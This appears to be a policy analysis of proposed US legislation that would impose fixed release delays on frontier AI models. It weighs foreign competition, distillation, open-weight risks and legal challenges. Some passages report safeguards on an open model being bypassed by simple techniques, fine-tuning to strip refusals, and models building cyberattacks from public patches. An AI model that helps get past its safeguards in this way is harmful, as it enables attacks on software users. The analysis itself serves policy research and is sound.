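Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill in September to permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The ban would set a common rule for what companies may build, without requiring legislators to decide how long to delay superintelligence. But it wouldn't determine when companies could release less powerful systems.

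### Objections from Cruz and the White House

Cruz complained that Warner's September bill gave officials too much authority. He prefers to rely on judges, an approach similar to the court procedure in Anthropic's draft. He also wants federal rules to prevent a patchwork of state laws. His view matters especially because he chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which received both S.5061 and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

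The White House objects to the burden of regulation more generally. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed state rules on frontier AI because it worries that overregulation would chill development. On 19 November, the day the SAFE AI Act was outlined, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

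A plain delay, which leaves officials little discretion, would answer Cruz better than it would answer Trump, because it slows every release.

The patchwork objection is also weaker for a delay than for most rules. If Congress required 45 days and California required 60 from the same starting event, a company selling nationwide would wait 60, and so would its rivals. Different starting events or definitions would cause more trouble, since a company might then have to track several waiting periods for one model.

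Supporters of binding standards reply that companies decide how far voluntary measures go. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups made this argument in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, asking for mandatory standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff wrote that legislation was necessary to make independent monitors "a requirement of all companies", a point closer to the argument about competition.

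Neither the letter nor Schiff's essay argues specifically for a fixed delay. A binding standard would require the same safeguards of every company, but a company that met it quickly could still release its model first.

Senators tried to reach a compromise. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that in mid-September they were discussing a legal duty for AI companies to take reasonable steps against harm, and that the Commerce Secretary could have asked for proof. The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the morning of 29 September. Warner asked for his vote later that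 day.

The industry could also regulate itself under government supervision. Leading AI companies have proposed a body modelled on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, and King & Spalding cites reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with them. Brokers generally have to belong to FINRA. If the law also required AI developers to join the new body, it could impose the same delay on all of them. If membership were voluntary, the company most eager to release its model would stay out.

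Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its session ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, according to Hashim and colleagues, but a bill will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. The White House's task force on superintelligence has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The deadline is the same for every company, but it doesn't restrict when they may release a model.

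## What happens when foreign developers stand outside the statute?

A law that applies to sales in a country covers every company that sells there, wherever it is based. A foreign company's business in the rest of the world falls outside the law.

S.5061, the earlier of Warner's two bills, shows how this works. Its 21-day duty applies before a provider "introduces into interstate or foreign commerce" a frontier model. Interstate commerce is trade between American states, and foreign commerce is trade between the United States and other countries. The U.S. Senate text has no test of nationality, so the answer depends on where the trade goes:

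- A Chinese developer sells access to a hospital in Ohio. The sale crosses the American border, so the duty applies.
- An American developer sells access to a bank in Frankfurt. The duty applies again, and the company can't avoid it by launching in Europe first.
- A Chinese developer sells access to a phone company in Brazil. Neither side is American, so the duty almost certainly doesn't apply.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) supports the answer on Brazil. The Court held that American statutes apply only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, and that a general mention of foreign commerce is not clear enough.

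It is harder to say whether the bill covers an American company's Irish subsidiary that runs the model on Irish servers for German customers. The bill doesn't define "provider" or "foreign commerce" in its definitions or its access clause, so a court would have to decide. The fine applies for each day that a model "controlled by that person" is on sale, which might help the government reach the parent company.

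Hawley and Blumenthal's U.S. Senate bill also covers deployment in interstate or foreign commerce, and the U.S. House of Representatives used nearly the same words in the title of the FRONTIER Act.

The phrase puts American companies at a disadvantage in Brazil, where they have to wait and their Chinese competitors don't. Congress could fix that by applying the delay only to sales to American customers. But then American companies could release a model everywhere else on the day they finished it, and a criminal in São Paulo could use it to attack a hospital in Ohio.

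S.5061 would also be harder on Chinese companies operating in the United States than a plain waiting period would be, because it requires providers to give the NSA their models' weights. A Chinese company might refuse to give its most valuable asset to an American intelligence service, or Beijing might forbid it. The access window could therefore become a ban on Chinese models with secret weights.

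### A rival five months behind

Suppose developer A, an American company, finishes a model on day 0 and would test it for 10 days. Developer C, a foreign company, finishes an equally good model on day 150 and also tests for 10 days. A 45-day minimum has these effects:

| | A ships | C ships | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | Day 10 | Day 160 | 150 days |
| 45-day minimum, sales in the United States | Day 45 | Day 195 | 150 days |
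| 45-day minimum, sales elsewhere | Day 45 | Day 160 | 115 days |

A's lead among American customers does not change, because both companies have to wait. Everywhere else, A loses the 35 days that the law adds to its schedule. If A had planned to test for 45 days anyway, as the careful developer in the earlier examples did, the law would not have delayed its release in either market.

For sales that the law doesn't reach,

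A's lead = days between the finishing dates + C's testing time − the longer of A's testing time and the legal minimum.

The loss doesn't grow with each generation of models. If both companies finish a new model every 180 days, A ships its second on day 225 and C ships its second on day 340, so A's lead is again 115 days. It would still be 115 days after ten generations, because the law delays A's sales but not its training.

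That changes if waiting slows A's research. A earns less during the extra 35 days and learns later how customers use the model and where it fails. If this made each new model 5 days late, A's lead would fall to 70 days by the tenth generation. In the worst case, A couldn't start on a new model until it had customers' reactions to the last one. Each generation would then slip by the full 35 days, and C would be ahead by the fifth. That seems unlikely, since A still has revenue and feedback from its older models and can use the unreleased one in its own research.

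The result changes if C finishes only 20 days after A. C tests for 10 days and ships abroad on day 30, 15 days before A ships on day 45. Under a 45-day minimum, C ships first whenever it finishes less than 35 days after A. A 90-day minimum would raise that threshold to 80 days.

### How far behind are Chinese developers?

The research group Epoch AI has found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, so the foreign companies that matter most here are the Chinese ones closest behind. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

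The gap may have been narrower in 2026. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, a group in which Chinese developers lead, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, measures the gap between American and Chinese models by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark task. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the difference between the two. CAISI then looks for the American model with the same ability as the new Chinese one and counts the months between their release dates.

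By this method, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report implied a gap of about two months. CAISI's figure is probably better, because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some non-public ones that DeepSeek couldn't have trained for. However, CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the answer.

Two months later the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model matched the overall ability of an OpenAI model released about six months earlier, and it matched a four-month-old Anthropic model at cybersecurity tasks. The gap was therefore smaller in cybersecurity, one of the skills that worry legislators most.

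Other reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look small. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, reported around 3% in October and called it the lowest on record, though Stanford's figure was lower.

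Two models' scores can differ by only a few percentage points on a test even when one model is several months behind the other. On one set of contest mathematics problems in CAISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 97%. Both solved nearly every problem, which left little room for a difference. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44%. Their combined scores were 1,260 and 800, on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

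The case of a rival 20 days behind looked more realistic in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Four days later, a joint test by the British and American institutes found that Kimi K3 performed significantly worse than the newest frontier models at cyberattacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

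Moonshot has since released a newer version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It took 93 days to match one closed American model, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The best closed models were still 11 to 12 points ahead on a separate index.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose work Gan and others used, estimates in *How to pace the US frontier* that the American lead is about four to eight months.

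Most of these gaps run from one release date to another, so they already include the time each company spent testing. The extra days that a law adds therefore come straight off the gap. A company that now tests for 10 days would wait another 35 days under a 45-day minimum and another 80 under a 90-day minimum. With a month counted as 30 days, this much would be left:

| Estimate | Gap now | Left after a 45-day minimum | Left after a 90-day minimum |
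|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | 210 days | 175 | 130 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 240 days | 205 | 160 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 overall | 180 days | 145 | 100 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 at cyber tasks | 120 days | 85 | 40 |
| AI Futures Project | 120–240 days | 85–205 | 40–160 |
| EconoTimes, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | 58 | 13 |
| DeepSeek's own benchmarks | 60 days | 25 | −20 |

A 45-day minimum keeps the leading American company ahead of China on every estimate, even the one that puts China closest. A 90-day minimum is riskier. The estimates are for the best American model of the time, so an American company already three months behind the American leader could easily fall behind a Chinese company after a 45-day wait.

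### Learning from released models

In the calendar, C works independently of A, but Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models. In *distillation*, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Nobody outside A can do this with a model that A hasn't released, so a delay for A may also slow C.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, gives examples. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model.

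If C's schedule depends entirely on A's release, A's lead is 150 days with or without the law. Without it, A releases its model on day 10, and C finishes on day 150 and ships on day 160. With it, A releases on day 45, and C finishes on day 185 and ships on day 195. If C is delayed by only half of A's extra 35-day wait, A loses 17.5 days of its lead, compared with 35 if C isn't delayed at all.

It is hard to know how much a delay on American releases would slow foreign developers. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American companies stopped completely, China would need about a year to catch up. If Chinese developers could keep up their present pace alone, they would need only four to eight months. The estimate therefore implies that without American work they would move at one third to two thirds of their present pace. But that work includes algorithms, which they can also get through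 publications, departing staff and theft, and a release delay stops none of those.

In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also mattered.

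The best recent evidence comes from Z.ai, which planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November and missed the date. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributed the delay partly to American companies getting better at blocking distillation. This suggests that access to American models affects a Chinese company's release dates. But in the same week Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on a much smaller existing model, and credited its performance to a new design, a sign that the company isn't only copying.

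This effect will probably be small for other reasons too. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and it still requires computing power. During the wait, C can keep querying A's previous model. Blocking distillation directly also works, without making paying customers wait. A bill from August, S.5252, would act against foreign adversaries who extract key features of closed American models (PolicySoup's *S. 5252 (119th)*).

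The effect is also weakest when A's lead is short, which is when A needs it most. A rival that finishes 20 days after A has built its model before A's 45-day legal wait ends, so it can't have learned anything from A's new release. Slowing copiers protects a long lead, which the delay wouldn't have threatened much anyway.

### China's own check before launch

China already requires companies to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before they launch a generative AI service that can influence public opinion. The requirement comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, and applies to services offered to the Chinese public. In practice, regulators also test the model themselves, and companies need their approval to launch.

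The tests are largely about speech, so a model could pass them and still be good at writing malware. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies have to keep at least 2,000 test questions covering risks such as political content, discrimination and privacy breaches. The model has to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it shouldn't answer.

The process has no fixed length. The rules on algorithm filing give the regulator 30 working days once the papers are complete, but preparing them and answering questions takes longer, and lawyers who handle filings commonly estimate several months. The search company Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 and opened it to the public at the end of August. That interval is only a loose guide, because the rules themselves took effect two weeks before the opening. Chinese companies now release new versions every few months, so probably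 not every version waits that long.

This helps developer A very little. The measures cover services to the public in mainland China, but not research or services that a company offers only abroad. If C's filing took 60 days, C would launch at home on day 210 but could still start selling in Brazil on day 160. The leading American companies haven't offered their models in mainland China, so they wouldn't win the customers that C was missing at home. Even strict delays in both America and China can leave Chinese companies free to sell in every third country.

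### Does a delay hand over the lead?

Opponents of regulation often argue that any delay helps China. Their best argument is that customers may stay with whatever they install first, so a company that arrives 35 days later in Brazil may lose some of them for good. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese AI with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after Congress warned them in 2012, because it was cheap and it worked, and replacing it later cost billions.

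But the committee itself attributes customers' choice of Chinese models mostly to price, the freedom to modify them and performance close to the frontier. Someone who settles for a cheaper model that is six months behind isn't choosing by release date, so releasing an expensive model 35 days sooner probably wouldn't change much for that customer.

The objection also conflates a lead in sales with a lead in technology. In the example, A finishes its model 150 days before C with or without the law. During the wait, A can use the model for research, and the American government could use it too if A agreed. Someone worried mainly about military power therefore has less reason to oppose a release delay than a cap on research, because the cap would reduce the technological lead.

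The AI Futures Project proposes limits on AI development, including a possible temporary pause, and argues that they are worthwhile even without China's cooperation. China might follow the example, since it wants safe AI too. If it doesn't, the United States has time to spare and can speed up again when Chinese dominance looks imminent. The group also doubts that racing would protect the American lead, because American companies can't yet keep a determined government from stealing their models. A company that slowed down and used the time to improve its security might be further ahead at the critical time.

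If a lead of four to eight months can cover a temporary pause in development, it can cover 35 extra days before a release. The plan to speed up again is the weak point, because it depends on noticing a close rival in time. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. A month is quick for a thorough evaluation, but a rival 20 days behind would have released its model before the evaluation came out. Congress could let officials suspend the delay when a foreign developer came within, say, 60 days. American companies would then have a strong incentive to cite the rival's own benchmarks, which in DeepSeek's case put it within that range.

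Other policies may change the gap more than a release delay would. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Moonshot, one of the closest rivals, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely, according to The Business Times. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months. These are forecasts from the first weeks of a new rule, and Chinese companies have found ways around earlier rules.

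Better chip controls can extend how long a domestic rule works, but not indefinitely. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing development in the United States alone can gain "at most a year or so", while an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades. A short release delay could stay in place for more than a year or so because it doesn't use up the research lead, but only while every foreign developer remains more than about 35 days behind.

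Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals for more durable, international rules. They list three reasons why researchers prefer such rules: the supply chain for AI chips is global, so checking compliance takes several countries; the harm crosses borders; and competing states may neglect safety just as companies do. They propose a treaty that would require audits of models above a threshold of computing power and let a network of national safety institutes pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

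An international release delay could be much simpler. The United States and China could each apply the same wait to their own companies' sales abroad, and S.5061's wording comes close to doing this for American companies. China would have to extend its rules beyond services offered to its own public, but its companies already need a regulator's approval to launch. As with a domestic delay, the hard part would be checking when each company had finished its model. This would require inspectors or tamper-proof records that both governments accepted.

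Getting that far would take trust that the two governments haven't shown. When Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, the regulators defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitment, according to AsiaOne. In November Washington announced its new chip restrictions two days before a summit in Shenzhen where Trump and Xi Jinping were expected to meet.

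## Do open-weight releases defeat a delay?

A foreign company that sells only in Brazil can take an American developer's customers there, but its model stays on its own computers. If it publishes the weights, anyone in the United States can download them for free. It isn't clear whether S.5061 would treat a free download from a server in Beijing as commerce.

Open weights therefore weaken an American release delay. They also make the delay more valuable where it applies, because no later review can withdraw a model's weights once they are published.

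### No recall

O'Brien and colleagues list five things a developer can do when a deployed model turns out to be dangerous: block certain users, limit how often they query the model, restrict features, forbid some uses or shut the model down. All five depend on the developer controlling access, and O'Brien and colleagues call them largely unenforceable for open models.

In late February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but the copies kept spreading. Even a huge model is easy to copy. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at half a byte each would fill 1.4 terabytes, less than many ordinary hard drives hold, though running it takes far more expensive equipment.

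Suppose a dangerous model causes one unit of harm a day. If the developer runs it as a service and withdraws it after 30 days, the harm is 30 units. If the developer releases the weights and people misuse them for 300 days, the harm is 300 units, so a review that catches the danger before release prevents ten times as much harm.

In summer 2025, OpenAI twice delayed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In June, Sam Altman postponed the release until later in the summer because the research team had done something unexpected that was worth waiting for. On 11 July, about a week before the new date, he postponed it again for more safety tests and didn't say for how long. He explained, "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." OpenAI published the model, in two sizes, on 5 August.

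Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company trained the model further in biology and hacking. The model still fell short of OpenAI's threshold for high risk.

Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K2, on the day of OpenAI's second postponement, so OpenAI waited while a rival shipped. But the wait lasted only about three weeks, and OpenAI earned its money from other models.

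### The protective period

Delaying a model prevents misuse only while criminals can't get the same ability elsewhere. The *protective period* is the time from the model's planned release until an openly available model matches it. The delay that actually protects anyone is then

useful delay = the shorter of the days the law adds and the protective period.

Suppose developer A would release a model on day 10, and an open model will match it 64 days later, on day 74. A 45-day minimum moves A's release to day 45, and all 35 extra days fall within the protective period. A 90-day minimum adds 80 days, but the last 16 do nothing to stop a criminal who can already download the open model. A one-year minimum would waste 291 days. (If the open developer learns from A's answers, delaying A also delays the match, and less is wasted.)

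In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score to when a major open model with the same score had its weights released. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It was still the best open model on 3 December, when the gap had grown to 93 days. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

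The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when Amazon published it on 1 December. By then K3.1 Pro had been available for 27 days and scored higher, at 337 to Ergo's 323. Unless Ergo was better than K3.1 Pro at something dangerous, making Amazon wait another 45 days would have protected nobody from misuse.

A delay can leave defenders with less time to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders who can already use the best closed models. If developer A sells its model as a well-guarded service from day 10, defenders have 64 days with it before an open-weight model matches it on day 74. If the law delays their access until day 45, they have 29 days. A release delay therefore needs an exception that gives defenders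 early access.

*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 enabled trusted defenders to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The paper, written about five months after the announcement, says that comparable models had arrived. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own, and in the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues published the paper for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models.

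After defenders find a vulnerability, they still have to fix it and get the fix to users. Publishing a fix can help attackers until users install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Some people think the end of the period matters less than this suggests. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. Lambert expected that attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of an existing problem. More than a month after GLM-5.3 came out, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. A run of critical software vulnerabilities followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert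 (2026) largely stood by the argument, but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. An attacker still has to do more than find a flaw. The Firefox attack, for example, works only on someone who visits the attacker's website.

### How the gap differs by skill

The four-month average gap that Epoch AI found for 2026 equals 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap in hacking is longer. Barry estimates it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, based on GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's combined cyber score.

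AISI tested the older GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and it did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In attacks on simulated company networks, one of which requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan.

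| Skill | Open model | Months or days behind |
|---|---|---|
| Overall (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, when its weights came out | 64 days |
| Overall (Epoch AI) | The best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking, combined score (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
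| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | The best open models | About 7 months |

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare for a test they have seen.

K3.1 Pro's performance relative to commercial models is especially uneven. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, reports that it scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. On a test of rebuilding whole programs, it scored 31.5%, compared with 65.0% for a commercial model. The protective period can be almost over for one ability and have months left for another, so a legislature that sets a single number of days has to decide which danger it cares about most.

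Closed developers' safeguards may partly explain why open-weight models lag in hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on Claude's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Moonshot would have had few answers of that kind to copy. If so, strong safeguards on closed models lengthen the time before open-weight models catch up. But Moonshot's next model was much better at hacking, so the effect didn't last long in this case.

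### What Moonshot removed, and when it published

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro as a service on 23 October. Before publishing the weights, it wanted to make the model less useful to attackers. It had noticed that the model's hacking skill rose with longer training, and traced the increase to security material in the general training data and security exercises in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

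Moonshot removed some training data to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that data. The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But the older K3 had solved only 33.3% of the tasks, so removing the data took away a small part of what the extra training had added.

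Moonshot also stated a rule that its open releases should not go beyond what existing models can already do in hacking. It said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, welcomed the published comparison but pointed out that nobody outside the company can check it, since it relies on an internal test.

Twelve days passed between the launch of the service and the release of the weights. Outsiders can use such an interval to test a model while its developer can still decide to withhold the weights. In July, British and American officials published an assessment that found K3's safeguards failed to stop it from carrying out attacks. Moonshot still released the weights four days later, according to Forkast.

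A law could require developers to launch a model as a service before releasing its weights, and to wait longer between the two. If Moonshot had had to wait 45 days after launching the service, K3.1 Pro's weights would have come out on 7 December, 97 days behind the closed frontier instead of 64. Moonshot is based in Beijing, so only China could easily have imposed that wait.

### Should an equal public model end the wait?

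If an equally capable model is already free to download, publishing another seems to add no risk. In the committee's rule, *s* is close to 1, and a delay deprives users of some benefit while preventing almost no harm. A statute could waive the delay in such cases, which would have allowed Ergo to be released at once.

K3.1 Pro has to be compared with other open models, not with closed ones as in Moonshot's rule, because a criminal using a closed model has to get past filters and may lose the account. A better argument for K3.1 Pro is that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same hacking test. By that measure, K3.1 Pro gave attackers nothing new, although Moonshot ran the test for both models.

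If two models are equally capable, the one that is much cheaper to run can be more dangerous. On short hacking tasks, AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro comparable to Claude Opus 4.5. On the tasks that both solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 a task and Opus cost $12.50. Someone with $1,000 could attempt about 3,570 such tasks with DeepSeek and 80 with Opus.

Small differences would also add up. If officials waived the delay for any model up to 5% more capable than the best open one, ten successive open releases could raise the capability of the best open model by 63% without any developer waiting.

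The waiver would also weaken the law's protection against a race. Suppose developer A finishes an open-weight model on day 0 and publishes it on day 45, while developer B finishes an equal one on day 20. Without the waiver, B can publish on day 65. With it, B and any other developer with an equal model can publish on day 45, as soon as A's weights are out, so A loses its 20-day lead.

Even so, some waiver seems sensible, because a delay that protects nobody is hard to defend. Officials can at least download an open model and test it themselves, without relying on its developer's scores. They would need to be quick, because a comparison that took a month, like CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, would save a developer only about two weeks of a 45-day wait. They could decide faster if they kept an up-to-date list of what open models can already do for each type of danger.

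### Thousands of modified versions

People who download open weights often train them a little further and publish the result, for example to teach a model Welsh or to remove its refusals. If each modified version had to wait 45 days, the law would produce thousands of filings about mostly harmless changes, and it still wouldn't stop a criminal from modifying the model in private.

However, exempting every modification would leave a large gap. A developer could wait out the delay period with a weak model and then publish a strong one as an update. K3.1 Pro, for example, is a modified K3 with the same base and much more training, which raised its hacking score from 33% to 81%.

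A legislature could use computing power to decide when a modified model counts as new. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes responsible for it as a new provider only after using more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. That rule would exempt nearly all hobbyists. It might also exempt K3.1 Pro, but Moonshot hasn't published the figures needed to tell. The FRONTIER Act's July text instead adds the operations used in fine-tuning to those used in the original training run. Under a literal reading, a student who spends an evening fine-tuning a published model already above the threshold might have made a frontier model.

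A more workable rule would make the original developer wait once, and during that time test versions of the model that its own staff had tried to make dangerous. OpenAI ran tests like this in 2025. Anyone else who modified the model would have to wait only if they used a lot of computing power or clearly added a dangerous skill.

Websites that host models could help enforce a release delay. The largest, Hugging Face, is an American company and hosted more than two million models by 2025. A law could require it to hold any upload above a certain size until the developer showed that the delay had ended, exempting smaller models. The law could also require the site to remove a model on official notice. Matching banned files by their hashes wouldn't be enough, because any modified copy would have a different hash.

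Anyone blocked from Hugging Face could download a model from a Chinese site such as Alibaba's ModelScope, or from a file-sharing network with no central host. The French company Mistral has launched models by posting a file-sharing link. It may be better to enforce a delay through cloud companies, since few people own the chips to run a model with trillions of parameters. A rule that stopped American clouds from offering an embargoed model would affect most legitimate businesses, but a determined criminal could rent chips abroad.

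### Is a delay on weights a prior restraint?

American courts are especially suspicious of a *prior restraint*, a rule or order that stops speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government cited national security. If publishing weights is speech in the same sense, a compulsory 45-day wait would be very hard to defend in court.

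The closest legal cases concern software. In the 1990s the government required a licence to post encryption programs online. An appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) that source code can be speech and that the licensing system was a prior restraint. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the law targeted what the program did, regardless of the ideas it expressed.

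Weights seem closer to the DVD program. Programmers write source code partly for each other to read, whereas nobody reads through a model's trillions of weights. But researchers study weights to learn how a model works, and much of what the model produces is text. No appeals court appears to have decided the question. In January 2025 the Commerce Department restricted exports of the most powerful closed models' weights but exempted published ones. It dropped the rule in May.

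If a court followed *Corley*, the government would have to show that the delay served an important purpose without burdening much more speech than necessary. A fixed delay is easier to defend than a licence because it gives officials no discretion over what people publish and ends automatically. But it also holds back harmless models. Applying the delay only to models with dangerous capabilities would reduce that problem, but might look more like content regulation than a computing-power threshold would.

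Waiving the delay for abilities that are already public would help the law survive a court challenge. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. About six months later a Wisconsin newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case.

### The burden on open developers and academics

Open models have benefits that a paid service can't easily match. AISI notes that users can run them privately, adapt them and rely on them not to change. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. In theory, openness can also slow a race, as ideal publication does in Gan's model.

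Defenders use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems like the one that stopped that attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

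A large closed developer can spread the cost of lawyers and testing over billions of dollars in revenue. A group that gives its models away has no sales to cover that cost, and it may worry about liability for versions made by others. A delay could also hold up research that other groups are waiting to build on. These are good arguments against costly paperwork but weaker ones against the wait itself, which doesn't widen the gap between open and closed models if both wait equally long. An open developer also gives up less than a closed one by handing its weights to the government for testing, since it plans to publish them anyway.

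Few academics could train a model with 10²⁶ operations, so a computing threshold would mostly not affect them, provided it didn't count the original training when they modify someone else's model. S.5061 threatens them more because it covers a model that someone *could modify* to perform well at dangerous tasks, and anyone can modify an open model. Congress could exempt universities, but then a company could have a university partner publish its model's weights, which everyone else could download the same day.

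## What does a fixed delay cost, and does the waiting time buy safety?

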